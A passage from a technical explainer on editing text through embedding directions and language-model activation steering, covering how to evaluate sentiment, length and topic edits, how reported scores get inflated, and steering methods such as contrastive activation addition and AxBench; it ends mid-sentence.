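We can still study a map by taking the difference between the edited and original embeddings for a thousand texts, scaling each difference to length 1 and averaging them. If the average has length m, then m is the average cosine similarity between the individual moves and their shared direction, and one fixed vector accounts for a fraction m² of the scaled moves' total squared length. For the two moves at the start of this section, (1, 3) and (1, −3), m is 0.32 and the fraction is 10%, so a fixed direction would work poorly. If m were 0.9, the fraction would be 81%, and the shared direction might achieve most of the edit with almost no computation.

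This measures only how consistent the map's moves are, so the quality of the edited texts would need a separate check. But it would separate two reasons for using a text-specific method that the experiments above don't distinguish. Some texts may need a different direction, and others may need only a different strength. If only the strength differs, a program can keep one inspectable direction and raise α for each text until a classifier detects the attribute in the decoded output.

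## Measuring whether an edit succeeded

An edit succeeds if the new text has the requested attribute, keeps everything the edit wasn't meant to change, and reads well. Researchers usually score these separately, as target success, content preservation and fluency. All three average scores can look good even when few individual texts meet all three criteria. The content an edit should preserve depends on the attribute being changed, so we have to decide what that content is before we can measure preservation.

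### One review, three edits

Take this invented review of a guesthouse:

"We stayed at the Marlow guesthouse in Whitby for two nights in May. Our room was spotless and had a view of the harbour. Breakfast cost £9 and was excellent, although the kitchen can't cater for nut allergies. The owner, Ruth, lent us a map of the cliff path."

Halving the original text means choosing which facts to drop. "Our room at the Marlow guesthouse in Whitby was spotless and breakfast was excellent, but the kitchen can't cater for nut allergies" is 22 words long, down from 49. It loses the dates, the view, the price, Ruth and her map. A version that kept the map and dropped the nut warning could be just as short, but it would be much worse for a reader with an allergy. A fair judge therefore needs to know which facts are essential, and should also reject any claim that the original doesn't support.

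Reversing the review's sentiment can't preserve every fact, because a sentence like "Our room was filthy" contradicts the original. A fair judge would require the guesthouse, dates and price to stay the same, and complaints about the room and breakfast to replace the praise. But someone who asks for a "more negative" text may only want the same facts in a gloomier tone, such as "The £9 breakfast was excellent, but useless to anyone with a nut allergy." The Yelp experiments tested reversal. A user who wants a pessimistic description of a novel, as Linus Lee did, presumably wants only the tone to change.

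Changing the topic is the hardest case. Suppose the review should be about car hire:

"We hired a car from Marlow Motors in Whitby for two days in May. The car was spotless and had a new satnav. Insurance cost £9 and was excellent value, although it doesn't cover the tyres. The owner, Ruth, lent us a map of the coast road."

This version keeps the structure, the praise, the price and Ruth. A version with a different price and no Ruth might be just as good, and the request doesn't specify whether to keep those details.

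| Part of the review | Half the length | Negative | About car hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marlow, Whitby | Keep | Keep | Whitby can stay, but the business must change |
| Two nights in May | Can go | Keep | No clear answer |
| Spotless room, excellent breakfast | Keep the praise | Reverse | Praise something else |
| £9 | Can go, but can't change | Keep | No clear answer |
| No food for nut allergies | Keep | Keep | Replace with another drawback |
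| Ruth and the map | Can go | No clear answer | No clear answer |
| First person, past tense | Keep | Keep | Keep |

Researchers should write such a list for each test text before seeing any outputs. If two people write the lists independently and often disagree, the preservation score will partly depend on whose list the judge received. For topic edits, it may be more honest to test only the items everyone agrees on, such as point of view, tense and sentiment.

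### Target success

Target success is the share of test texts whose edited version has the requested attribute. For length, a program can count words and check whether the result falls in a range chosen beforehand, say 40% to 60% of the original. The count is exact, but the test is easy to pass. For example, cutting the guesthouse review off after "harbour" passes because it leaves 24 of the 49 words.

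For sentiment or topic, researchers usually train a classifier on labelled texts and run it on the outputs. The classifier gives a yes or no, so it can't distinguish mild disappointment from fury. It also doesn't compare the output with the source text. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025) mentions that a system can raise its score by printing random sentences in the target style.

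Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation*, compared automatic scores with human ratings of texts that several language models had rewritten to change the sentiment or remove toxic language. For English sentiment, the classifier's results had a correlation of 0.51 with the human ratings, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. GPT-4's ratings on a scale had a correlation of 0.92. For Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, the correlation was only 0.16 when it rated texts on a scale, but 0.49 when it answered yes or no.

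A strong language model can judge sentiment well, but the choice of model and the wording of the question matter a lot. Comparing two texts may be easier than rating one. In the nine-language detoxification benchmark from *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025), native speakers saw the original and rewritten sentences in random order and chose the more toxic one, or neither. Asking which sentence is more negative would work the same way, and it would catch small changes that a classifier misses when it gives both versions the same label.

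### Content preservation

Most studies measure preservation by comparing the output with the source, using BLEU, BERTScore or the cosine similarity between the two texts' embeddings. BERTScore pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text, using vectors that depend on context.

None of these measures distinguishes the requested change from a mistake. Suppose we want to make "Breakfast cost £9 and was excellent" negative. "Breakfast cost £9 and was dreadful" changes only the sentiment, as intended, while "Breakfast cost £19 and was excellent" gets the price wrong and leaves the sentiment unchanged. Both share five of the source's six words. An unchanged copy shares all six, so it gets the best score.

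Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, tested how much this matters by building 500 rewrites covering six kinds of edit. For each source sentence, one rewrite changed the style a lot but kept the content, and another stayed closer to the original wording but contained a factual error. For the headline "President of China lunches with Brazilian President", the first rewrite had the two presidents "strengthen important ties over lunch", while the second said that the Chinese president "enjoys lunches with the Brazilian first lady".

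Three people rated how well each rewrite preserved the content. The table shows how each measure correlates with the human ratings, for ordinary outputs from sentiment systems and for the new rewrites. The Llama 3 model received the source, the rewrite and the requested style.

| Measure | Ordinary sentiment outputs | Sentiment, planted errors | All six edits, planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.50 | −0.82 | −0.17 |
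| Cosine similarity | 0.51 | −0.50 | 0.01 |
| BERTScore | 0.53 | −0.38 | 0.11 |
| BLEURT | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

On ordinary outputs, the similarity measures look acceptable, and better than the language model. With planted errors, BLEU scores the wrong rewrites higher than the correct ones. Pauli and her co-authors suggest that good outputs in the older datasets happened to resemble their sources, so similarity could be mistaken for preservation.

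The reversal is partly due to the test's design, which deliberately keeps the bad rewrites close to the original wording. The sentiment part also has only 50 rewrites. The test shows that these measures can fail badly, but not how often. However, embedding edits often do keep most of the wording while getting the meaning wrong. SONAR has changed dollar figures and reversed a statement while keeping nearly every other word, and outputs with such errors would get a high BLEU score.

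Pauli and colleagues also propose a cheaper measure that takes the requested style into account. A language model estimates the probability of each word in the output under three instructions, to rewrite the source in the new style, to paraphrase it, and to repeat it. The score is

C = (1/n) Σᵢ log max(pᵢ(style), pᵢ(paraphrase), pᵢ(repeat))

where n is the number of tokens in the output. A word lowers the score only if all three instructions make it unlikely. "Dreadful" is likely under the first, and "£9" under the third, but "£19" is unlikely under any of them. With an eight-billion-parameter model, the correlation across all six edits was 0.57. On sentiment, however, it was only 0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero. The formula also covers only the words that appear in the output, so it may miss some of the facts that a shortened text leaves out.

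QuestEval checks facts by generating questions and comparing the answers it gets from the source and from the output. Its correlation across the planted-error test was only 0.21, so this seemingly more direct method is hard to automate.

Similarity scores also need a baseline for unrelated texts. In *The Semantic Bottleneck*, Landau, Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026) tried to reconstruct sentences from recordings of a listener's brain activity by predicting each sentence's embedding and inverting it. The reconstructions had an average BERTScore of 0.830, but the score was still 0.819 when noise replaced the brain signal. A score of 0.82 in this setup can therefore mean that the output has almost nothing to do with the source. Because different implementations put BERTScore on different scales, an editing study should report the score for its own outputs paired with the wrong sources.

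### Fluency

The usual measure of fluency is perplexity, which comes from the probabilities that a language model gives to each token:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁))

A perplexity of 20 means that the typical token had a probability of about 1 in 20. Predictable text therefore scores well, whether or not it is good. "The food was great and the service was great" will probably have a lower perplexity than an accurate sentence about cuttlefish. Short texts also tend to have higher perplexity than long ones because the model has less context for its predictions, so shortening a text can look like a loss of fluency.

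In the study by Mukherjee and colleagues, GPT-2's perplexity had a correlation of only 0.13 with human ratings of English sentiment edits, compared with 0.43 for GPT-4's ratings. Language models produced most of the texts in that study, and if nearly all were fluent, there was little variation to detect. Perplexity would probably do better on older latent-space edits such as "the food is entirely and beef". It is reasonable for detecting broken text, but a small difference in perplexity between two systems that both produce readable text means little.

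### People and language models as judges

Human ratings are the usual standard for checking all these scores. However, *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a 2021 survey of 97 style-transfer studies, which found that studies often described their human evaluations incompletely and that the procedures weren't standardised. A content rating of 3.5 in one study may therefore not be comparable with a 3.5 in another.

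Some raters may also be unable to do the task. The evaluation in *HyperStyler* (2026), a paper on imitating particular authors, began with a screening test. Raters read five texts by each of two authors, then had to say which author wrote another text. Only those who got three such questions right could take part. Someone guessing would pass one time in eight, so the screen is fairly weak, but it removes most people who can't see the difference. A study of formality or an author's voice might need a similar screen, though a sentiment study hardly would.

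A larger comparison suggests that newer language models aren't automatically better judges. Jangra and de Wynter (2026), in *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them*, collected human ratings in ten languages of texts that language models had rewritten in the style of another text. They then compared 32 automatic measures with the ratings. These are rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the scores, averaged over the ten languages:

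| Measure | Style | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance, counted in single characters (Levenshtein) | 0.06 | 0.41 |
| LaBSE embeddings | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.07 | 0.45 |

Two of the strongest models available were nearly useless at ranking style, while a small open model did much better. This is consistent with GPT-4's 0.92 on sentiment, because judging whether a text matches a reference's style is much more subjective than telling praise from complaint. A judge that works for sentiment may therefore fail when the goal is "more like my own writing".

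The language models were only slightly better than the simple measures at judging factual accuracy, but there were few errors to detect. In four languages, including English, between 84% and 94% of the rewrites had the best possible rating for accuracy or for not borrowing content from the style reference. Jangra and de Wynter compared GPT-5.5's judgments with people's, using only pairs in which people clearly preferred one rewrite. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.88 for accuracy and 0.01 for style.

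They argue that correlations are themselves misleading. LaBSE's similarity to the reference rose with human style ratings in most languages but fell with them in Frisian and Japanese, so the average came out near zero. They therefore trained a separate model for each language to predict the human ratings from each measure, and tested it on texts it hadn't seen. Their quality score is

Ψ = (MAE₀ − MAEₘ) / (MAE₀ − MAE_H)

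Here MAEₘ is the average error of the predictions, MAE₀ is the error from always guessing the average rating, and MAE_H is the error of one human rater in predicting the others. If these are 0.7, 1.0 and 0.4 points, Ψ is 0.5, which means the measure's error is halfway between the error from always guessing the average and that of a human rater.

After this calibration, the best single measures of style were LaBSE and a count of copied text. Both scored 0.43, higher than the strongest language models. Combining all the measures gave 0.78. Calibration needs human ratings for the same language and kind of edit, so a researcher testing a new direction can't reuse another study's calibration and would first have to collect a few hundred ratings.

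A strong language model is probably the most sensible judge of embedding edits, if it is given the source, the request and a list of what should stay. People should check a sample of its decisions, including some on outputs with planted errors. If the judge accepts an output that changes "£9" to "£19", its preservation score can't be trusted, however well it agrees with people on easy cases.

### Success on the same text

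Suppose a system edits 100 texts. Eighty have the requested sentiment and 70 preserve the content. The number that do both could be anywhere from 50 to 70:

| | Least overlap | Most overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Right sentiment, content preserved | 50 | 70 |
| Right sentiment, content lost | 30 | 10 |
| Wrong sentiment, content preserved | 20 | 0 |
| Wrong sentiment, content lost | 0 | 20 |

In general, if a share a of the texts passes one test and a share b passes the other, the share that passes both is at least a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of a and b. If the two tests were independent, 56% of the texts in this example would pass both. Adding a fluency test that 90% of the outputs pass widens the range, so that between 40% and 70% pass all three.

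The low end is quite plausible. If a program leaves 20 of 100 texts unchanged, it fails the sentiment test on those 20 but preserves their content. If it changes the sentiment of the other 80 but keeps the content of only 50 of them, it scores 80% on sentiment and 70% on content, yet only half the edits are usable. Human ratings can show the same tension. In one sentiment dataset that Pauli and colleagues examined, ratings for sentiment change and content preservation were negatively correlated (−0.34), although the two rose together in datasets on formality and simplification.

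Many papers combine the two averages with a geometric mean, the square root of their product. For 80 and 70, this gives 74.8, which is higher than the largest possible joint success rate, so the geometric mean is not itself a success rate. It may still be useful for ranking systems, though combined scores can be poor at that too. Mukherjee and colleagues took the geometric mean of the best established measures of style, content and fluency, and its rank correlation with people's overall ratings of English sentiment edits was 0.02, compared with 0.62 for a single overall rating from GPT-4.

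### How scores become inflated

EDDPM is a text autoencoder with a built-in diffusion model, and its editing test shows how much the reporting of a result can matter. In *Unified Generation, Reconstruction, and Representation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) computed a mean-difference direction from 100 positive and 100 negative Yelp sentences, then moved other sentences along it to change their sentiment. Each embedding had 128 numbers. A classifier judged the sentiment, BLEU measured overlap with the input, and the overall score was the geometric mean of the sentiment and BLEU scores. The first column below gives the BLEU score for reconstruction without an edit.

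| System | Reconstruction BLEU | Requested sentiment | BLEU after the edit | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentOps | 87.6 | 71.5% | 45.9 | 57.3 |
| EDDPM | 92.1 | 77.6% | 42.1 | 57.1 |
| Optimus with denoising | 86.1 | 74.7% | 34.8 | 51.0 |
| GPT-4, with 20 examples | 100 | 80.5% | 30.1 | 49.3 |
| GENIE | 58.5 | 20.8% | 55.2 | 33.9 |
| AR-Diffusion | 64.1 | 4.6% | 62.7 | 17.0 |

The team tried strengths from 1 to 5 in steps of 0.5 and reported the best result. This is good practice if they chose the strength on separate validation sentences, but if they chose it on the test sentences, the score is probably too high. If all nine strengths were equally good and each score varied independently by about 2 points because the test set is finite, the best of the nine would exceed the true value by about 3 points on average. The real errors would be correlated because the same sentences appear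 at every strength, so the inflation would be smaller, but it could still easily exceed the 0.2-point difference between LatentOps and EDDPM.

Picking the best-scoring edit strength separately for each text greatly inflates results. If each of nine strengths has an independent 30% chance of success, at least one will succeed 96% of the time. A demonstration that shows only the best attempt for each sentence could then look almost perfect, while a user who tries one strength would fail on 70% of texts. A program may still choose the strength for each text if it follows a fixed rule that doesn't use the final judge's scores.

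**Judging with the model that guided the edit.** Classifier-gradient methods move an embedding until a classifier predicts the target. If the same classifier then scores the edited embedding, every edit counts as a success unless the search failed to reach the target. Scoring the decoded text is better, but a classifier that relies on the word "delicious" to identify good reviews will both push texts toward that word and score them higher for containing it. Wang, Hua and Wan avoided this by training a separate classifier for evaluation. Ideally, the second classifier should also be trained on different data, because two classifiers trained on the same restaurant reviews may learn the same shortcut.

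The problem also affects measures of preservation. LatentOps decodes 20 candidates and uses BLEU with the source to help pick one, so a high final BLEU is partly a result of that choice. Selecting this way is legitimate, since a real user would also have the source, but preservation in the chosen output should be scored with a different measure. Likewise, cosine similarity in the space where the edit took place mostly measures how far the program moved the embedding, not the errors the decoder then made.

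A system can score well on content preservation by leaving the text unchanged. AR-Diffusion has the highest BLEU after the edit but almost never changes the sentiment. Its BLEU was 64.1 before any edit and 62.7 after, so the edit seems to have done very little. Nearly all the lost overlap was already missing from the reconstruction. Someone who looked only at the content column would pick this system. The geometric mean is enough to detect this extreme case, but not a system that fully edits most texts and leaves the rest unchanged. A study should therefore report how many texts came out the same as at α = 0, and give the preservation score for successful edits alone.

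The overall scores also don't show whether GPT-4 or EDDPM produced more usable edits. GPT-4 changed the sentiment slightly more often but scored lower on BLEU, which penalises rewording even when it preserves every fact.

### A fairer test

Suppose we want to test a "more negative" direction computed from restaurant reviews. We first write down what should stay in each test text and settle on the judges. Each text then goes through four conditions, with the same decoding settings wherever the autoencoder is involved:

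| Condition | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction at α = 0 | Errors the autoencoder makes without an edit |
| A random direction of the same length | Damage caused by moving the embedding at all |
| The sentiment direction at several strengths | How sentiment and content change together |
| An instruction to a current language model | Whether editing the embedding is worth the trouble |

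Studies omit the random-direction control more often than any other. Suppose 30% of outputs contain a wrong name after a move in the sentiment direction. If a random move of the same size also produces wrong names in 30% of outputs, a cleaner sentiment direction won't fix them, and we need smaller moves or a better decoder. If the random move produces them in only 5%, the sentiment direction is probably causing the errors. One random vector could be unusual, so it makes sense to use ten or more.

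Landau and colleagues ran a control similar to this one, adding increasing amounts of random noise to sentence embeddings, inverting them, and measuring how much BERTScore fell. For SONAR and OpenAI's ada embeddings, a fitted curve explained over 90% of the variation in the scores, so the damage grew predictably with the noise. For a T5 model with 768 dimensions, it explained only 33%. They did not compare the noise with an attribute direction, so their test shows how sensitive each space is to movement, but not whether a good direction would do less harm.

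The prompted model should be current. GPT-4 was a fair choice in 2024, but beating it means little now. The model should get one attempt per text if the embedding edit gets one, and the judges shouldn't know which method produced which output. To compare edits of different strengths, we can ask the model for "slightly more negative" and "much more negative" text, though these won't correspond exactly to values of α.

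The full curve over strengths matters because any single α can make one method look better than it is. If one system reaches 60% target success with 50% preservation, and another reaches 80% with 35%, we can't tell which is better until we compare their preservation at the same target success. We can then choose one strength using validation texts and report joint success on the test texts at that strength.

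Some of those texts should come from domains that weren't used to compute the direction, such as work emails or hospital notes. Their results need separate rows in the table. A direction that works on 75% of restaurant reviews and 15% of hospital notes has an average of 45%, which is far from its success rate in either domain.

The main result should be the share of texts that pass every criterion at once. With 100 texts and a true rate of 60%, chance can easily move the measured rate by 10 points in either direction, or by about 5 points with 400 texts. Running both methods on the same texts makes the comparison more precise, because we can use McNemar's test, as *HyperStyler* does for its style ratings, to ignore the texts on which both succeed or both fail. If only the prompt succeeds on 30 texts and only the embedding edit succeeds on 12, equally good methods would produce a gap that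 large by chance less than 1% of the time.

### Length in SONAR and ada

The results of length edits may depend heavily on the embedding space. In September 2026, Landau and colleagues reported that SONAR embeddings group sentences by length much more than OpenAI's ada embeddings do. They wanted a space in which length didn't dominate, because the duration of a brain recording reveals roughly how long the sentence is, and a network could exploit that without learning any of the meaning.

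Sentence length correlates with the leading principal components of each embedding space, the directions along which its embeddings vary most. The rank correlation was 0.819 for SONAR, 0.569 for the T5 model and 0.432 for ada. On a two-dimensional plot, long and short sentences occupy different regions in SONAR but are more mixed in ada.

This is encouraging for shortening text in SONAR, and it fits the earlier finding that one SONAR coordinate changes almost linearly with length. If length is one of the main ways SONAR embeddings differ, a modest number of examples should be enough to find the length direction. Real sentences also spread widely along that direction, so a fairly large step may still end up near other real sentences.

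But long sentences usually contain more information as well as more words. Moving along the direction might therefore remove information instead of expressing it more briefly, and could delete the nut allergy along with the map. A correlation with word count can't distinguish these possibilities. One way to test them is to use pairs that differ in wordiness but state the same facts, and then check whether the edited texts keep the facts on the list.

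Because length has a larger effect on embeddings in SONAR, other edits there are riskier too. Suppose the negative examples are longer than the positive ones by a fifth of a standard deviation. If one standard deviation of length moves an embedding by 0.3, this imbalance adds an unwanted length effect of 0.06 to the sentiment direction, compared with 0.02 if it moves the embedding by only 0.1. Every sentiment or topic test in SONAR should therefore report word counts.

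One way to get a random control direction is to shuffle the labels on the example texts, subtract the two groups' average embeddings, and rescale the result. This direction tends to align with whatever varies most among the texts. If length accounted for 10% of the variation in a 1,024-dimensional space, a shuffled direction would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the length direction, compared with 0.03 for a vector with random coordinates. The shuffled control could therefore shorten or lengthen texts by accident. Using both controls would show how much of an edit's effect comes from moving along the directions in which the texts vary most.

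Despite their lower correlation with length, ada's embeddings may represent it along a direction in which texts vary less. We could still find that direction using carefully matched pairs, but the estimate would be noisier. Ada also has no decoder of its own, so the edit would rely on an inversion method that can lose exact wording after small movements. Landau and colleagues didn't move any embedding along a length direction and count the words in the decoded text. We can't say which space is better for shortening a text until somebody does that in both and also counts the lost facts.

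## Steering a language model's internal activations

Researchers also add direction vectors to ordinary language models, which have no single embedding that stands for a text. Activation steering changes the model's internal vectors while it writes:

h′ᵢ = hᵢ + αv

Here hᵢ is the model's state for token i at a chosen layer, v is the direction and α is the strength. The direction is often a mean difference, so the arithmetic is the same as in an embedding edit.

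A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the token's current state as input and adds a vector to it, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. Steering adds another vector to the total, and the later layers process the result as if the earlier layers had produced it.

An embedding represents a finished text, so an edit moves it only once. A language model's internal state mainly helps predict the next token, so steering a 100-token answer usually means adding v about 100 times. The computation at each token also depends on the steered states of earlier tokens. A steered answer doesn't have to preserve a source text, because there may not be one. If we ask for a poem about the sea and steer toward gloom, the poem may be gloomy without being a gloomy version of the one the model would otherwise have written.

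We can put a source text in the prompt and ask the model to rewrite it while we add a steering vector to its activations. Some of the edit then comes from the prompt, so a fair test has to measure how much the vector contributes.

### Making GPT-2 repeat a sentence

One early experiment combined steering with embedding edits. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, looked for vectors that would make GPT-2 write particular sentences, without retraining GPT-2. They used its smallest version, which has 12 layers and states of 768 numbers. For each sentence x, they started with a random vector z and adjusted it by gradient descent to maximise

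Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁, z)

The objective is an autoencoder's reconstruction loss with the sign reversed, except that training changes only the vector z. GPT-2 serves as the decoder, and gradient descent replaces the encoder by finding z. To generate text, GPT-2 starts from a start-of-text marker, with z added to its internal states, and outputs the most probable token at each step.

They tried this on 256 sentences from films, books, news and Wikipedia. Reconstruction depended heavily on where they added the vector:

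| Where the vector is added | BLEU, every token | BLEU, first token only |
|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings | 34.0 | |
| Layer 6, after self-attention | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Layer 7, after the feed-forward step | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| All layers | 100.0 | 91.7 |
| Just before the output | 6.7 | |

In the middle layers, adding the vector at the first token alone was enough for GPT-2 to generate the whole sentence. Later tokens could get the information only by attending to that position, so GPT-2 can evidently decode a sentence from one hidden state.

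Subramani and colleagues calculate that the vector takes 1,536 bytes at the usual precision, more than the 900 or so bytes needed for the characters of a 128-word sentence. Halving the vector to 384 numbers lowered BLEU to 83.3. GPT-2's knowledge of English did help it recover sentences. Sentences from books were easier to recover than the same sentences with their tokens shuffled, and random tokens were harder still.

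The space was also fairly orderly. For 63 of the 64 book sentences, eight different random starts all led to vectors that reproduced the sentence perfectly. Averaging the eight vectors for each sentence still gave a BLEU of 99.4, which would be unlikely if the vectors were scattered and the points between them decoded to nonsense. But when Subramani and colleagues sampled 24 random points using the average and spread of real vectors, only five decoded to full sentences. The other 19 decoded to single tokens or phrases, much like points in the empty regions of early autoencoders.

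They then edited sentiment by adding a mean difference computed from 100 positive and 100 negative Yelp sentences. "The desserts were very bland" stayed the same at strengths of 0.5 and 1, then became "the desserts were very tasty" at 1.5 and 2. "The taste is excellent!" also stayed the same at 0.5 and 1, but became "the taste is bitter and bitter taste is bitter taste is bitter" at 1.5 and "the taste is unpleasant" at 2. Text autoencoders show similar jumps.

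The language model had not been trained as an autoencoder, but over a range of steering strengths it balanced changing the sentiment against overlap with the source about as well as contemporary autoencoders, including the denoising model of Shen and colleagues. That denoising model kept little of the source's wording at its highest success rates, so matching it is a modest result. Most later steering methods keep the attribute direction but drop the vector that encodes the sentence, so their output no longer has to match a source.

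### Contrastive activation addition

In 2023 Nina Rimsky and colleagues introduced contrastive activation addition, a simple recipe for finding and applying a steering vector. Suppose we want a model to be more pessimistic:

1. Write many questions with two possible answers, such as "Will the picnic be fun? (A) Yes, everyone will enjoy it. (B) No, it will probably rain."
2. Run the model on each question followed by the letter of the pessimistic answer, and record its state at that letter in a chosen layer.
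3. Do the same with the letter of the optimistic answer, and subtract the second state from the first.
4. Average these differences to get v.
5. Give the model a new prompt and add a multiple of v to its states in the same layer.

In symbols, with y⁺ for the answer that shows the trait and y⁻ for the other,

v = (1/N) Σ [h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)]

The pessimistic answer should be A half the time and B half the time, so that the effect of the letter cancels out of v.

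### The same vector can push inputs in opposite directions

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested this recipe on 40 datasets, most of them about a persona or behaviour. They used two chat models, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Qwen 1.5 (14 billion), and chose one layer in each by testing every layer on validation questions.

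They measured how strongly a model favoured the answer with the trait by the difference between two logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities:

m = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)

An increase of 1 in m multiplies the odds of that answer by about 2.7. For each question, they measured m at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line, whose slope is the question's steerability. A positive slope means the vector works as intended, and a negative one means it does the opposite.

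Steerability varied widely within every dataset, and each dataset had some questions with negative slopes, meaning the vector pushed the model's answers the wrong way. In several datasets, this happened on almost half the questions. An average slope can hide this. If 60 questions have a slope of 2 and 40 have a slope of −1, the average is 0.8, which looks like a modest success even though the vector has the opposite of its intended effect on 40% of the questions.

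Part of the variation came from the answer format. The vectors often worked better when the desired answer was one letter rather than the other, or "Yes" rather than "No", although Tan and colleagues had balanced these in the training questions. Balancing keeps the letter out of v, but the model can still respond more strongly to v when the answer is B. In some datasets much of the variation remained unexplained.

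A vector that worked with the original prompts usually also worked when extra instructions encouraged or discouraged the trait. Across datasets, steerability in the two settings had a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. But vectors transferred less well when the new prompt changed the model's unsteered behaviour a lot. This is inconvenient because people usually steer a model to make it do something it wouldn't otherwise do.

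Steering also tended to work well or poorly on the same datasets in both models, with a correlation of 0.77, so the trait and its examples seem to matter more than the model. Tan and colleagues add that any continuous function looks linear over a small enough region. Successful steering on inputs that resemble the training examples is therefore weak evidence for the linear representation hypothesis, which requires the same direction to work everywhere.

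All of this concerns a model's choice between two letters. A vector might change that choice without making the model's essays gloomier, or make the essays gloomier without changing the choice.

### Predicting which vectors will fail

The disagreement between examples turns out to be useful for predicting failure. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* measures it as the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference dᵢ and the steering vector:

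agreement = (1/N) Σ cos(dᵢ, v)

Vectors with higher agreement steered more reliably, as did vectors whose positive and negative examples formed clearly separate groups. Both correlations were statistically significant, but they don't prove that poor agreement causes the failures.

Researchers can check agreement before generating any text. Pairs that didn't go into v are better for this, because even random differences agree a little with their own average. For 50 random pairs in a space with many dimensions, this agreement would be about 1/√50, or 0.14.

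Low agreement could mean that the examples mix several behaviours under one name. Splitting "negative" into angry, sad and disappointed might then produce three usable vectors, but the correlation alone doesn't show that it would.

### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering with prompting on written answers. They took 500 concepts from the labels of sparse autoencoder features for Gemma 2, an open model from Google, and tested the versions with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Each steering method that learns from labelled data had 144 example texts per concept, half with the concept and half without.

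They then gave the model ordinary instructions while steering it toward an unrelated concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

S = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer rated 2, 1 and 2 on the three scales scores 1.5 overall, and one with a zero on any scale scores 0, so fluency can't make up for never mentioning the bridge. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the best using half of the concept's ten instructions, and reported scores on the other half.

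They also tested how well each method detects whether a text contains the concept. The score is the chance that a random text with the concept ranks above a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | |
| LoRA | 0.615 | |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Mean difference | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
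| Linear classifier | 0.098 | 0.940 |

LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small additions to its weights, and LoReFT trains a small change to its internal activations. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single vector both to detect a concept and to make the model write texts that contain it.

The last row is the clearest evidence here that detecting an attribute is different from controlling it. The linear classifier detected concepts as well as the mean difference did, but steered far worse. Both steered much worse than a prompt did.

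The gap was also wider on the larger Gemma model, where prompting scored about 1.07, compared with about 0.71 on the smaller one. The mean difference scored about 0.24 on both. Raising the steering strength didn't help much, because with every method the model followed instructions less well as the strength increased.

The training data may have put the mean difference at a disadvantage. GPT-4o mini wrote the texts that contained each concept, while the Gemma model being steered wrote the ones that didn't, so the mean difference would also include differences in the two models' writing styles. A control in which the same model wrote both groups would show how much this mattered. Removing the mismatch probably wouldn't close a gap this large, though ReFT-r1's much better score shows that a single vector can steer better than the mean difference did.

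AxBench doesn't measure editing, since a steered answer can get full marks without resembling the unsteered one. It scores whether the answer follows the instruction, which is only roughly comparable to preserving a text's content.

### Better labels for the features

The sparse autoencoder's score depends on whether its labels describe what the features do. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that poor labels were much of the problem. They replaced the automatic labels with tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and matched a feature to a tag if the feature was active mostly in posts with that tag.

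A feature counted as present in a post if it was active on more than a certain share of the tokens. Jørgensen and Hansen scored each match between a feature and a tag by how rarely the feature appeared without the tag and the tag without the feature. They dropped rare tags, along with features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, and kept the 50 best matches on each site. Then they steered the larger Gemma model with these features. They chose each feature's strength using instructions that didn't count toward that feature's score.

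At several sites, the features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. They still did worse than prompting overall, but they included the concept almost as well. The selected features steered well even without the filter for effects on the output, so a label based on when a feature is active can also predict what it does.

Feature steering scores about as well as LoRA, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because LoRA's comes from the original AxBench concepts rather than the new labels. Prompting also improved on the new labels, perhaps because topics like baseball are easier to write about than the old ones, and LoRA might have improved too. Jørgensen and Hansen also kept only the best-matched features, so their result shows that some features are good controls but doesn't help someone whose attribute has no good match. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage"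 to the model and doubt that it suits production use.

### Replacing the fixed vector with a flow

A fixed vector v moves every state in the same way. *UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) instead trains a network to compute a separate move for each state from a written description, such as "Be concise and harmless".

Training starts with a real state a₁ and random noise a₀, and mixes them:

aₜ = (1 − t)a₀ + ta₁

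As t goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line from noise to the real state, with velocity a₁ − a₀. The network takes as input the mixture, t, the layer, the token's position and a description of the text, and learns to predict this velocity. Following its predictions forward turns noise into a state that fits the description, while following them backward moves a state closer to noise.

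An edit of strength λ first runs backward from time 1 to time τ = 1 − λ, using a description of the current behaviour. It then runs forward to time 1 using the target description:

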